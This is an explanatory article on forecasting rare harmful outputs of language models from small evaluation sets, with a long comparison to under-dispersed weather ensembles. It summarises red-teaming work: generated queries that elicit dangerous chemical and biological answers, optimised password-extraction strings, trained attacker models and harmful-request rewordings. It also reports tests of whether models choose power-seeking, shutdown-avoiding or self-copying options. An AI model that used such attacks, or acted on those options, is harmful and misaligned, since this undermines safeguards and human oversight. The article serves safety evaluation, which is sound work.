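A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then deploy it to answer a billion, some of them riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier the worst ones will be. They measure p(x) on each test query and extrapolate from how fast it rises among the riskiest few. In their experiments the forecast was usually within a factor of ten of the actual value, but it applies only to queries from the same source as the test.

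### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has four steps:

1. Measure p(x) for every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log S(ψ), where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

The score rises with p(x), from −1.93 at p(x) = 0.001 to −1.53 at 0.01 and 0.37 at 0.5. It has no upper limit, so extending the line any distance never gives a probability above 1.

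The fitted line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. Since log(1/n) = −log n, this gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign slip.

Suppose that in the test, one query in 100 has a p(x) of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) of at least 0.01. From the first threshold to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If ψ follows a straight line, −log p falls by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows by another factor of ten.

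| How rare the query is | −log p | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The printed formula would give a forecast of 0.99 instead of 0.13 for one query in 100,000. The formula is probably wrong only in the text, since forecast errors that large would have ruined the reported results.

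Small changes in the test data can change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 query had a p(x) of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.04. With a p(x) of 0.02, it would be 0.29. A test of 1,000 queries contains only about one query that rare, so errors of this size are to be expected. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

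The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues argue for this type by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. The loss on a target output is −log p, and picking the most effective of n queries is, like training, a kind of optimisation. These arguments give a reason to try a straight line but don't prove that the scores will follow one, so the case for the method rests on how well it forecasts.

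### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they generated 100,000 queries designed to elicit the answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

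They forecast three quantities: the highest p(x) among n queries, the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and the chance of at least one harmful output (the aggregate risk). For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

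| Quantity forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit does worst on the second quantity because a small error in how high the tail reaches causes a large error in how rare a given height is.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, yet Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p(x) were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. An evaluator would need to know when such a miss is likely, but the method gives no estimate of its uncertainty. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal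 fit barely improved.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line underestimated the highest p(x) 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues forecast the level that one query in n exceeds. Because n queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above that level, even a perfect forecast would fall below the actual maximum 63% of the time. The line's rate is far below this, and also below the 50% that Jones and colleagues treat as unbiased, so it leans strongly towards caution.

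*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this bias to how the method assigns a rarity to each test score. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. This makes high scores look more common than they are, so the extended line tends to rise too fast. Other ways of assigning rarities would remove this part of the bias.

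### Fixed sentences in place of harmful answers

In most of these tests, for each question, Jones and colleagues chose one short sentence that answers it and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model, with no sampling. To forecast the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of one key word in the sentence, given the words before it.

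These stand-ins take little compute and are exact, but they depend on how varied a model's wording is. Suppose three models all give harmful answers with a total probability of 0.001. The first spreads this over 1,000 equally likely wordings, including the chosen sentence, so that sentence has a probability of one in a million. The second always words its harmful answers as the chosen sentence, which has a probability of 0.001. The third always uses a different sentence, so the chosen one has a probability of almost zero. Fine-tuning that only narrows the wording could therefore raise the stand-in a thousandfold or reduce it to almost zero while p(x) stays the same. Forecasts for a single model can still follow the trend in its stand-in, but comparing stand-ins between a base model and its fine-tuned version would be risky.

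Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to the real question. They sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per substance and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. When the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 among the later queries, 75% of the forecasts were also above 0.5.

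These results are encouraging, but the task was easier in one respect because the highest probabilities were often well above 0.1. A forecast cannot exceed the true value by a large ratio when that value is near 1. Simply assuming that the highest p(x) in the test would stay the highest gave an average error of 0.47.

Sampling noise can also create a false trend in the line. If every query had a p(x) of exactly 0.01, estimated from 100 answers each, the highest estimate would usually be 0.05 or 0.06 among 1,000 queries and 0.06 or 0.07 among 10,000, even though no query is riskier than any other. Checking the forecast against later queries doesn't reveal this problem, because their highest estimate contains the same kind of noise. More precise estimates of each p(x), for instance from importance sampling, would help.

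The method also needs ten test queries on which the behaviour has a measurable probability. If 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries include no harmful ones, every score is minus infinity, so there is no line to fit.

### Other behaviours, and a choice between attackers

The same method can forecast behaviour that no one is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular product. It wrote 35 prompts for each combination of 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three levels of example use. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. Here p(x) was the probability that it chose this option.

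Across individual questions, the average error for the highest p(x) was 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were larger, at 0.19 and 0.28, where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. When the score combined answers to ten questions, neither method was clearly better. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to short synthetic questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

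They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. The aim was to predict which model would find the query with the highest p(x) on a fixed budget, which buys fewer queries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The choice based on the forecasts was correct in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that was more often better would have been correct in 54%. It was correct 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. In one published example, the highest p(x) was larger for Sonnet's queries than for the same number of Haiku's and rose faster with the number of queries, but ten times as many Haiku queries did better. The target and the harmful sentence were the same in both cases, so the line depends on which model writes the queries as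 well as on which model answers them.

### Real prompts gave worse forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They defined p(x) as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p(x) was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 others that was about 60 times too low.

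These forecasts err on the dangerous side by being too low, whereas those of Jones and colleagues were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum split one set of prompts at random, so a change in the source of the prompts can't explain the example. They identify two other causes. The tail may not be straight, and if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast is too low. Or the later queries may include a rare and risky kind that the test happened to miss.

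They demonstrated the second cause with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. In each set of prompts, 0.32% were strings that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these strings, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. The test's ten highest scores therefore usually come only from ordinary attempts, so the line fitted to them carries no information about the optimised strings.

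Real prompts are probably more varied than 100,000 queries that one model wrote about one substance, and more likely to include rare kinds. This might explain why the forecast did worse on real prompts. The two studies also differ in their models, behaviour and test size, so the comparison only suggests that uniform queries make the forecast look better than it would be on real traffic.

To improve the forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model until its riskiest scores followed the line. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. Most versions of the training also made leaks less likely, but a version without safeguards improved the forecast while raising the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

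### Queries that the generator never writes

Jones and colleagues drew all 100,000 queries for a substance from one model, at temperature 1, with the same instruction each time. Each query is an independent draw from that model's distribution, so the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, as the method requires. The forecast therefore describes what would happen if the same model kept writing queries. It applies to users only if they write similar queries in similar proportions.

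Suppose the generator's queries follow the worked example, in which the forecast for one query in 100,000 is 0.13. Users send the same kinds of query, except that one in 1,000 is of a kind the generator never writes, for which p(x) = 0.5. Among 100,000 user queries, about 100 will be of this kind, so the highest p(x) will be at least 0.5, and these queries alone will produce about 50 harmful answers. Testing a million generated queries instead of a thousand would make the evaluator more confident in the forecast of 0.13 but would not make it more accurate for users' queries.

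The same problem is milder when the generator writes a kind of query too rarely rather than never. If the missing kind instead made up one in 100,000 generated queries, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 1% chance of including it, and a test of 300,000 would have a 95% chance. More queries can solve this problem, but the test would then be larger than the deployment it was meant to predict.

The accuracy figures from Jones and colleagues cannot reveal either fault, because the queries they forecast came from the same generator as the ones they tested. They say they did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and that attackers may adapt to the model. They also removed every query that contained the key word, to imitate attackers who don't already have the information, so the forecast leaves out people who know part of the answer and ask for the rest.

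When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest of their attack families and the later prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Estimates from another method also depend on the source of the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated prompts by drawing random points in a mathematical space and converting them to tokens using a second model's embeddings, so that anyone can reproduce the distribution of prompts. Estimates for the same target varied substantially with the choice of second model. They therefore recommend using one fixed distribution to compare models, and advise against reading the results as rates in deployment.

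### How narrow are automated attackers?

No one appears to have checked whether the queries in the Anthropic study are as varied as real users' queries. There is more evidence about models trained to attack other models, and it suggests that their attacks can become less varied while becoming more successful.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, which was also trained to resist. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every update it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value in all three runs. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded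 against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, at one point reaching 1.66 times its starting value. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that diversity was increasing. Tava decided when to stop training after seeing most of the results, so the reported confidence intervals are only approximate. Still, the three runs ended close together.

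A 38% loss in embedding distance gives little information about which kinds of attack have disappeared. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can be far apart in embedding space without differing in style or in the type of harm they seek. *Active Attacks* (2025) examined types of harm directly, using a classifier with 11 hazard categories. It reports that attackers trained with several earlier methods converged on prompts from a single category. Its own method, which changes the training environment as the attacker learns, found attacks in six categories. An evaluator who used this attacker to write test queries would still have no data on the other five.

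Rewarding variety directly has had mixed success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differ from a set of reference attacks. In one case, successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model, and the attacker did better on kinds of task it had not trained on but slightly worse on familiar ones. With some settings, training collapsed, and the paper has no explanation for this. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker for testing OpenAI's models and lists avoiding collapse to a single style among the attacker's design goals.

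Jones and colleagues instructed a model to write queries and did not reward it for successful attacks, so these results don't show that its queries were equally narrow. A trained attacker would distort the forecast in another way. Because it concentrates on what works, its queries would probably have a higher p(x) than most users' queries, and the forecast could be too high for the kinds of attack it favours and miss other kinds completely. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red-teaming shows where a model fails but not how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution of prompts.

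Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, which avoids the need for a generator. If privacy or cost rules that out, an evaluator could at least fit separate lines to queries from several generators and see whether the forecasts agree. Agreement would be weak evidence if the generators all miss the same kinds of query. A random sample of real queries can bound how common those kinds are. If the generators produce every kind of query found in a random sample of 1,000 user queries, then by the rule of three, other kinds make up at most about 0.3% of usage, with 95% confidence.

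### The same request in other words

Even a complete list of harmful requests can be too narrow a test if each request is worded only one way. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword the StrongREJECT queries without trying to get around any safeguards. Grok-3 refused for four queries and produced 25 rewordings of each of the other 309. They then estimated p(x) for every version by importance sampling. The table gives their results for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

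| Model | p(x), original wording | p(x), riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column shows the highest of 25 estimates, so chance errors tend to inflate it. But plain sampling on 100 of the queries confirmed the effect is real.

Some of the rewordings ask for something slightly different. In one original, the user wants to dispute a credit card charge to trick a shop into giving a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help to "proceed legally". Another rewording replaces spying on people with monitoring them. A model that answers the milder version may be responding to a real difference in the request. But why the model answers matters little for forecasting, because real users also ask for the same thing in more and less alarming ways.

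Angell and colleagues then used the rewordings to forecast the risk from queries outside the test. They pooled all 7,725, put a random 30% in a test set and treated the rest as deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose p(x) is at most τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues report that these forecasts closely matched the results for the deployment set.

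This formula uses the measured shares directly, without extending a line beyond them. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, it predicts that no future query will. The true share could still be 0.13% by the rule of three, in which case 1,000 new queries would have a 73% chance of including at least one above the threshold. The real uncertainty is greater because rewordings of the same request are clustered.

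The clustering also limits what we can conclude from the match. Angell and colleagues describe splitting the rewordings at random and do not mention keeping rewordings of the same request together. If each rewording went to either side independently, the chance that all 25 versions of a request landed on the same side is about one in 7,500, so almost every request would appear in both sets, with seven or eight wordings in the test and 17 or 18 in deployment. The result is good evidence that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of requests that the evaluator has already tested, but it does not show whether the method works for new requests.

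Suppose only one of the 309 requests is dangerous, in all 25 of its wordings. If the rewordings are split at random, the test set will almost certainly contain some of the dangerous ones, in about the same proportion as the deployment set, and the forecast will look accurate. If the split keeps all wordings of a request in the same set, there is a 70% chance that all 25 dangerous wordings are in the deployment set, in which case the forecast from the test set would be zero. This second split, with about 93 requests in the test set and 216 in the deployment set, would need no new sampling.

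## What is an under-dispersed ensemble in weather forecasting?

Weather forecasters also estimate the chance of rare events from samples whose members may be too alike. Each sample, called an ensemble, is a set of forecasts of the same event meant to show the range of possible outcomes. An ensemble is under-dispersed if its members vary less than the outcomes do. It then makes extreme weather look rarer than it is, and adding more members of the same kind doesn't help. Forecasters can at least measure the problem, because they can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather.

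### Why forecasters run many simulations

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a model calculates how that state will change. The estimate always contains errors, and even small ones can grow large within days because the atmosphere is chaotic. The model is also imperfect. Forecasters therefore run many simulations from slightly different starting states, and often vary the model as well. Together these simulations form an ensemble, and each one is called a member. If 10 of 58 members predict extreme heat, the forecast probability of extreme heat is 17%.

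That probability is only trustworthy if the ensemble is reliable, meaning that the observed outcome is statistically indistinguishable from a member. Someone shown the members' values and the observed value, shuffled and unlabelled, could only guess which one was real. One forecast isn't enough to judge whether an ensemble is reliable, since extreme heat may or may not follow a correct forecast of 17%, so forecasters pool the results of many forecasts.

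### The spread–skill ratio

The simplest test for under-dispersion is the spread–skill ratio, which divides the ensemble's spread by its error. The spread is the standard deviation of the members around the ensemble mean, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the ensemble mean and the outcome. The ratio is close to 1 for a reliable ensemble and below 1 for an under-dispersed one.

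Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, derive the exact value for a reliable ensemble. Suppose M members vary independently around a common centre with variance σ². Their mean then has variance σ²/M. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it also varies around the centre with variance σ², so the difference between the outcome and the ensemble mean has variance

σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (M + 1)/M.

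The ratio for a reliable ensemble is therefore √(M/(M + 1)), which is 0.95 for 10 members and 0.99 for 50.

The derivation also shows how an ensemble can be under-dispersed even if its members are independent draws from one model. An error that all members share shifts the ensemble mean without changing the spread, so comparing members with one another cannot reveal it. If the shared error has variance β², the error of a large ensemble's mean has variance σ² + β². With σ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the outcomes vary around the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread–skill ratio is 0.8.

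### The rank histogram

A rank histogram records where the outcome falls among the sorted members. Suppose an ensemble's three members predict 18, 20 and 23 °C. An outcome of 24 °C is above all of them and has rank 4, while an outcome of 19 °C has rank 2. If the ensemble is reliable, all four ranks are equally likely, so over many forecasts the histogram should be flat, with 25% of outcomes at each rank.

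If the members are too close together, the outcome too often falls outside their range, and the histogram is U-shaped. The table gives the expected histogram for three members when members and outcomes are normally distributed with the same mean and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of members | Below all three | Second rank | Third rank | Above all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
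| 0.5 | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

The bottom row is an over-dispersed ensemble, with a dome-shaped histogram. At 0.8, the U shape is easy to miss because in 100 independent forecasts, about 56 outcomes would fall outside the range of the members instead of the expected 50, with a standard error of 5.

Hamill (2001) warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U shape can also come from a bias that changes with conditions. If forecasts are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, outcomes will often fall below all the members in winter and above them all in summer. The pooled histogram will then be U-shaped even if the spread is right in both seasons, and the remedy is to correct the bias rather than widen the ensemble. Errors in the observations can also distort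 the histogram.

Hamill also warns that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. In the three-member example, suppose the members' standard deviation is 0.5 on half the days and 2 on the other half. The U shape from the first half and the dome from the second nearly cancel, leaving bars of 26%, 24%, 24% and 26%. The spread–skill ratio would reveal the problem, since it is about 1.1, compared with 0.87 for a reliable three-member ensemble. But if the standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.32, the ratio would also be 0.87, although the histogram would be slightly U-shaped. Dirkson (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, argues that neither kind of test is enough to establish reliability.

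Clustering is a problem here too, because today's weather resembles yesterday's. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated correlated series of forecasts and observations from the same distribution, and one of the resulting histograms had a clear slope, which would normally indicate bias. They also analysed 19 years of real two-day forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 US weather stations, estimating the uncertainty of each histogram bar by resampling blocks of about three months instead of single days. Most of the histograms were U-shaped with a slope, which suggests both too little spread and some bias.

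### What too little spread does to rare events

An ensemble with slightly too little spread can forecast common events almost as well as before but be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose again that outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the ensemble has the right centre but too little spread. The table gives the probability of exceeding each threshold.

| Threshold | True probability | Ensemble with standard deviation 0.8 | Ensemble with standard deviation 0.5 |
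|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.62% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.009% | 0.0000001% |

The first ensemble underestimates the probability of exceeding a threshold of 3 by a factor of about 15, because the threshold is 3.75 standard deviations from the ensemble's centre. The second underestimates it by a factor of over a million, because the threshold is six standard deviations away. These factors assume a normal distribution, but the error also grows with the threshold for other familiar bell-shaped distributions.

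Adding members to an under-dispersed ensemble makes its probability estimates more precise but does not correct their bias. With 50 members and a standard deviation of 0.8, there is a 99.6% chance that none exceeds 3. By the rule of three, the forecaster can then conclude only that the ensemble's probability is below about 6%, which is consistent with the true probability of 0.13%. With a million members, about 88 exceed 3, and the 95% interval runs from 0.007% to 0.011%. This interval correctly estimates how often further model runs would exceed 3, but it is far below the true probability for the weather.

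### How well dispersed are recent ensembles?

Dispersion usually changes with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is for. FourCastNet 3 is a neural network trained on past weather to produce ensemble forecasts. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, tested it with 50 members on forecasts started every 12 hours through 2020. The ensemble was slightly over-dispersed for lead times up to 24 hours and then became under-dispersed, before the rank histogram gradually flattened. They reasonably call the ensemble well calibrated overall, since its spread–skill ratio approached 1. But an average over all lead times could hide over-dispersion at some and under-dispersion at others.

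Xaurora, another neural network, has too little spread for most variables, especially in the first days of a forecast. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026, *Xaurora*) adapted it from a model that produces only a single forecast. They did not represent uncertainty about the starting state, but suggest that doing so could improve the early part of the forecast.

Gallant and Wilson studied rivers, using a much simpler ensemble. They trained ten neural networks to predict daily flow from weather data in 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the training examples. Their disagreement therefore doesn't include errors in the weather data or river measurements, and one would expect it to be smaller than the total error.

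The ensemble's spread was much smaller than its error, and the gap grew with predicted river flow. When Gallant and Wilson grouped the test days by predicted flow, the error was 2.1 times the spread in the lowest tenth and 4.3 times the spread in the highest. They also compared observed flows with each river's record from the training period, 1980 to 2005.

| Observed flow, compared with the training period | Error divided by spread |
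|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 |
| Above the maximum | 17.9 |

These figures are harder to interpret than those for predicted flow. A day is more likely to count as extreme if the river rose further than the networks predicted, so grouping by observed flow partly selects for large errors. Measurements of extreme floods are also less certain, although Gallant and Wilson argue that this can't explain such a rapid increase. The fourfold gap at high predicted flows is better evidence of what forecasters would face, since they know the predicted flow but not the observed one.

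Even so, the spread helped identify which predictions were likely to be worst. Removing the 10% of predictions with the largest spread cut the root-mean-square error of the rest to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the largest actual errors would have cut it to 14%. However, removing the 10% with the highest predicted flow cut it to 35%, so most of the benefit came from errors being larger when rivers are high. A forecaster could use this ensemble to decide which predictions to distrust, but would greatly underestimate how wrong they might be.

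### Better perturbations and several models

The most direct remedy is to make the members differ in the ways that real forecasts go wrong. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, note that adding simple random noise to the starting state gives neural-network ensembles too little spread. They instead used bred vectors, a method from conventional forecasting that finds the errors that grow fastest:

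1. Add random noise to an earlier state of the atmosphere.
2. Run the model for six hours with and without the noise, and subtract one result from the other.
3. Shrink or enlarge the difference to a chosen size and add it to the next state.
4. Repeat the run, subtraction and rescaling until reaching the start of the forecast.

Fast-growing patterns come to dominate the difference, while others fade. Adding the final pattern to the starting state gives one ensemble member, and subtracting it gives another.

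Mahesh and colleagues also trained 29 networks separately, each starting from different random weights, to represent uncertainty about the model. They tested each source of variation alone. The ensemble of 29 networks without perturbations was under-dispersed early in the forecast, when uncertainty about the starting state matters most, while the ensemble of one network with many perturbations was under-dispersed at three to five days. Combining the two brought the spread–skill ratio close to 1 at longer lead times, though most variables still had too little spread at first.

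Adding networks of the same design increased the spread until it levelled off at about 29 networks, which Mahesh and colleagues took as a sign that they had sampled this kind of network adequately. Training more of them would not remove errors caused by their shared design or training data. Using models with different designs can reduce this problem, as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

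### Correcting the spread against past outcomes

Forecasters can also adjust the finished ensemble. In the normal example with a standard deviation of 0.8, multiplying each member's distance from the ensemble mean by 1.25 would give the right probability at every threshold. Forecasters have to estimate the real correction by comparing past forecasts with what happened. One good source of past forecasts is a reforecast dataset, made by running the current model on many past dates. Hamill and Whitaker, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, used one to test two corrections. One removed the average bias. The other, an analogue method, used the weather that followed past forecasts similar to the current one, and it adjusted the spread as well.

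A single multiplier is often inadequate. In the river study, error rose by 1.3% for each 1% increase in spread, so a multiplier that was right at one level of spread would make the corrected spread about 19% too small when the original spread was twice as large. Gallant and Wilson therefore recommend a correction that depends on flow.

Walt and colleagues used a more flexible correction for Xaurora, with multipliers that depended on lead time and the size of the weather pattern. They fitted the multipliers to forecasts for 2021 and tested them on 2022. The spread then matched the error much better on average, and a standard score for probability forecasts improved by up to 15%. But forecasts with little spread remained overconfident. Multiplication has the largest effect where members already disagree and does nothing where they all predict the same value, so if every member misses a storm,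 the corrected members will miss it too.

Forecasts of rare events are also the hardest to correct, because there are few past cases to learn from. A correction that works well on ordinary days has to be extrapolated to conditions that the fitting data barely cover.

### What 7,424 members can add

Once an ensemble has about the right spread, adding members helps in studying rare events. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran each of their 29 networks from 256 perturbed starts, which gave an ensemble of 7,424 members. They compared it with the operational ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has 50. They produced 15-day hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather, from every day of June, July and August 2023. Running the hindcasts took about three days on 256 graphics processors.

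Most of their analysis concerns forecasts ten days ahead, where the spread–skill ratio is about 1. For averages over all land, the ensemble typically included a member four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five standard deviations would take roughly a million members. These distances are measured in standard deviations of the ensemble, so they would cover less of the real range if the ensemble's spread were too small. With a spread–skill ratio of 0.8, four standard deviations of the ensemble would equal 3.2 standard deviations of the outcomes.

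The larger ensemble also estimated its own probabilities more precisely. In a forecast near Shreveport, Louisiana, 1,340 of the 7,424 members (18%) exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, with a 95% interval of 17.1% to 18.9%. An ensemble of 58 members gave 17%, with an interval of 8.6% to 28%. Mahesh and colleagues note that the interval is narrower only because the ensemble has more members, and that uncertainty about the starting state and the model remains.

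The narrow interval may understate even the sampling error. It comes from resampling members individually, although each network produced 256 of them. If members from the same network had a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 255 × 0.01 = 3.55, and the interval should be nearly twice as wide.

The hindcasts did capture heat that the smaller operational ensemble missed. In 3.5% of warmer-than-average cases, none of the 50 operational members was as hot as the actual temperature. In the vast majority of these, the huge ensemble had at least one member that hot. For example, Kansas City reached a heat index (a measure that combines temperature and humidity) of 43 °C on 23 August. Ten days earlier, none of the 50 operational members had predicted both the heat and the humidity, but some of the huge ensemble's 7,424 members had. The two ensembles use different models,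 so size may not explain the whole difference. In another 0.32% of cases, the huge ensemble missed an event that the operational one captured.

Adding members did not make up for poor spread. The observed value fell within the range of the 7,424-member ensemble almost 99% of the time at ten days, but less often at four and seven days, which Mahesh and colleagues attribute to the worse spread–skill ratio at those lead times. The extra members added little to ordinary forecasts, improving overall probability scores by less than about 5% compared with 58 members. The most accurate of the 7,424 members was much closer to the truth than the best member of a small ensemble, but no one can tell in advance which member that will be.

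### UNSEEN: pooling forecasts to study unprecedented events

A method called UNSEEN, short for UNprecedented Simulated Extreme ENsemble, uses past forecasts to estimate the risk of events that have never occurred in the observed record. If forecasters have 40 years of seasonal forecasts with 25 members each, they can treat them as 1,000 simulated versions of the season instead of 40 observed ones. Researchers pool the forecasts only after three tests:

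- Independence: members that start from similar states must have diverged enough to count as separate samples. If pairs of members still correlate across years, the 1,000 seasons contain less information than their number suggests.
- Stability: the distribution of simulated weather must not drift as the forecasts run on. Otherwise, pooling different lead times would mix different climates.
- Fidelity: the simulations must be consistent with observations. Researchers draw many samples as long as the observed record from the simulations, and check whether the observed mean, standard deviation and measures of shape fall within the range of those samples.

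The fidelity test has limited power when the record is short. Suppose the real values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 40 years of observations, the observed standard deviation would fall within the 95% range of the simulations about 45% of the time. The model would then pass this part of the test, even though it underestimates the chance of exceeding 3 by a factor of about 15.

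The model can also produce extremes that are too large. Kelder, Wanders and colleagues (2022) examined 2,000 simulated years of monthly Amazon floods in *Interpreting extreme climate impacts from large ensemble simulations*. Some of the floods were far larger than any observed. Statistical tests couldn't establish whether these floods were realistic, because the observed record was short and might have missed them. The researchers then traced the floods' physical causes and found that they resulted from an unrealistic bias correction applied to the simulated rainfall before it entered the river model.

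## Where does the comparison with forecast ensembles hold for language models?

A weather ensemble can be too narrow because the weather is separate from the model that predicts it. A language model's answers can be too narrow in the same sense only if they are meant to represent something other than that model's own behaviour.

### What the samples stand for

Suppose an evaluator samples a model 1,000 times on one prompt to learn how often it gives a harmful answer. These draws are used to predict the model's next answer to that prompt under the same settings. That answer comes from the same distribution as the draws, so it is statistically indistinguishable from them, which is the definition of a reliable ensemble. If the draws are nearly identical, future answers will be too. The comparison with weather forecasting fails here because there is no separate real-world outcome whose spread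 the draws could understate. A thousand draws can still miss a rare answer, but taking more draws fixes that, whereas adding members to an under-dispersed weather ensemble does not correct its bias.

The same reasoning applies to the average rate μ if the prompts are a random sample from the population of interest. Answers to a few reused prompts will be more alike than answers to new prompts, but the design effect accounts for this.

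The comparison holds when the samples stand for something else. In each case, a different kind of outcome could reveal that they are under-dispersed.

| What the samples stand for | Outcome that could show they are too narrow |
|---|---|
| The same model, prompts and settings | None |
| People | Real people's answers to the same questions |
| Future users | What users write, and how the model responds |
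| Another model, or a later version | Draws from that model on the same prompts |
| Events in the world | What happens |

### Simulated people

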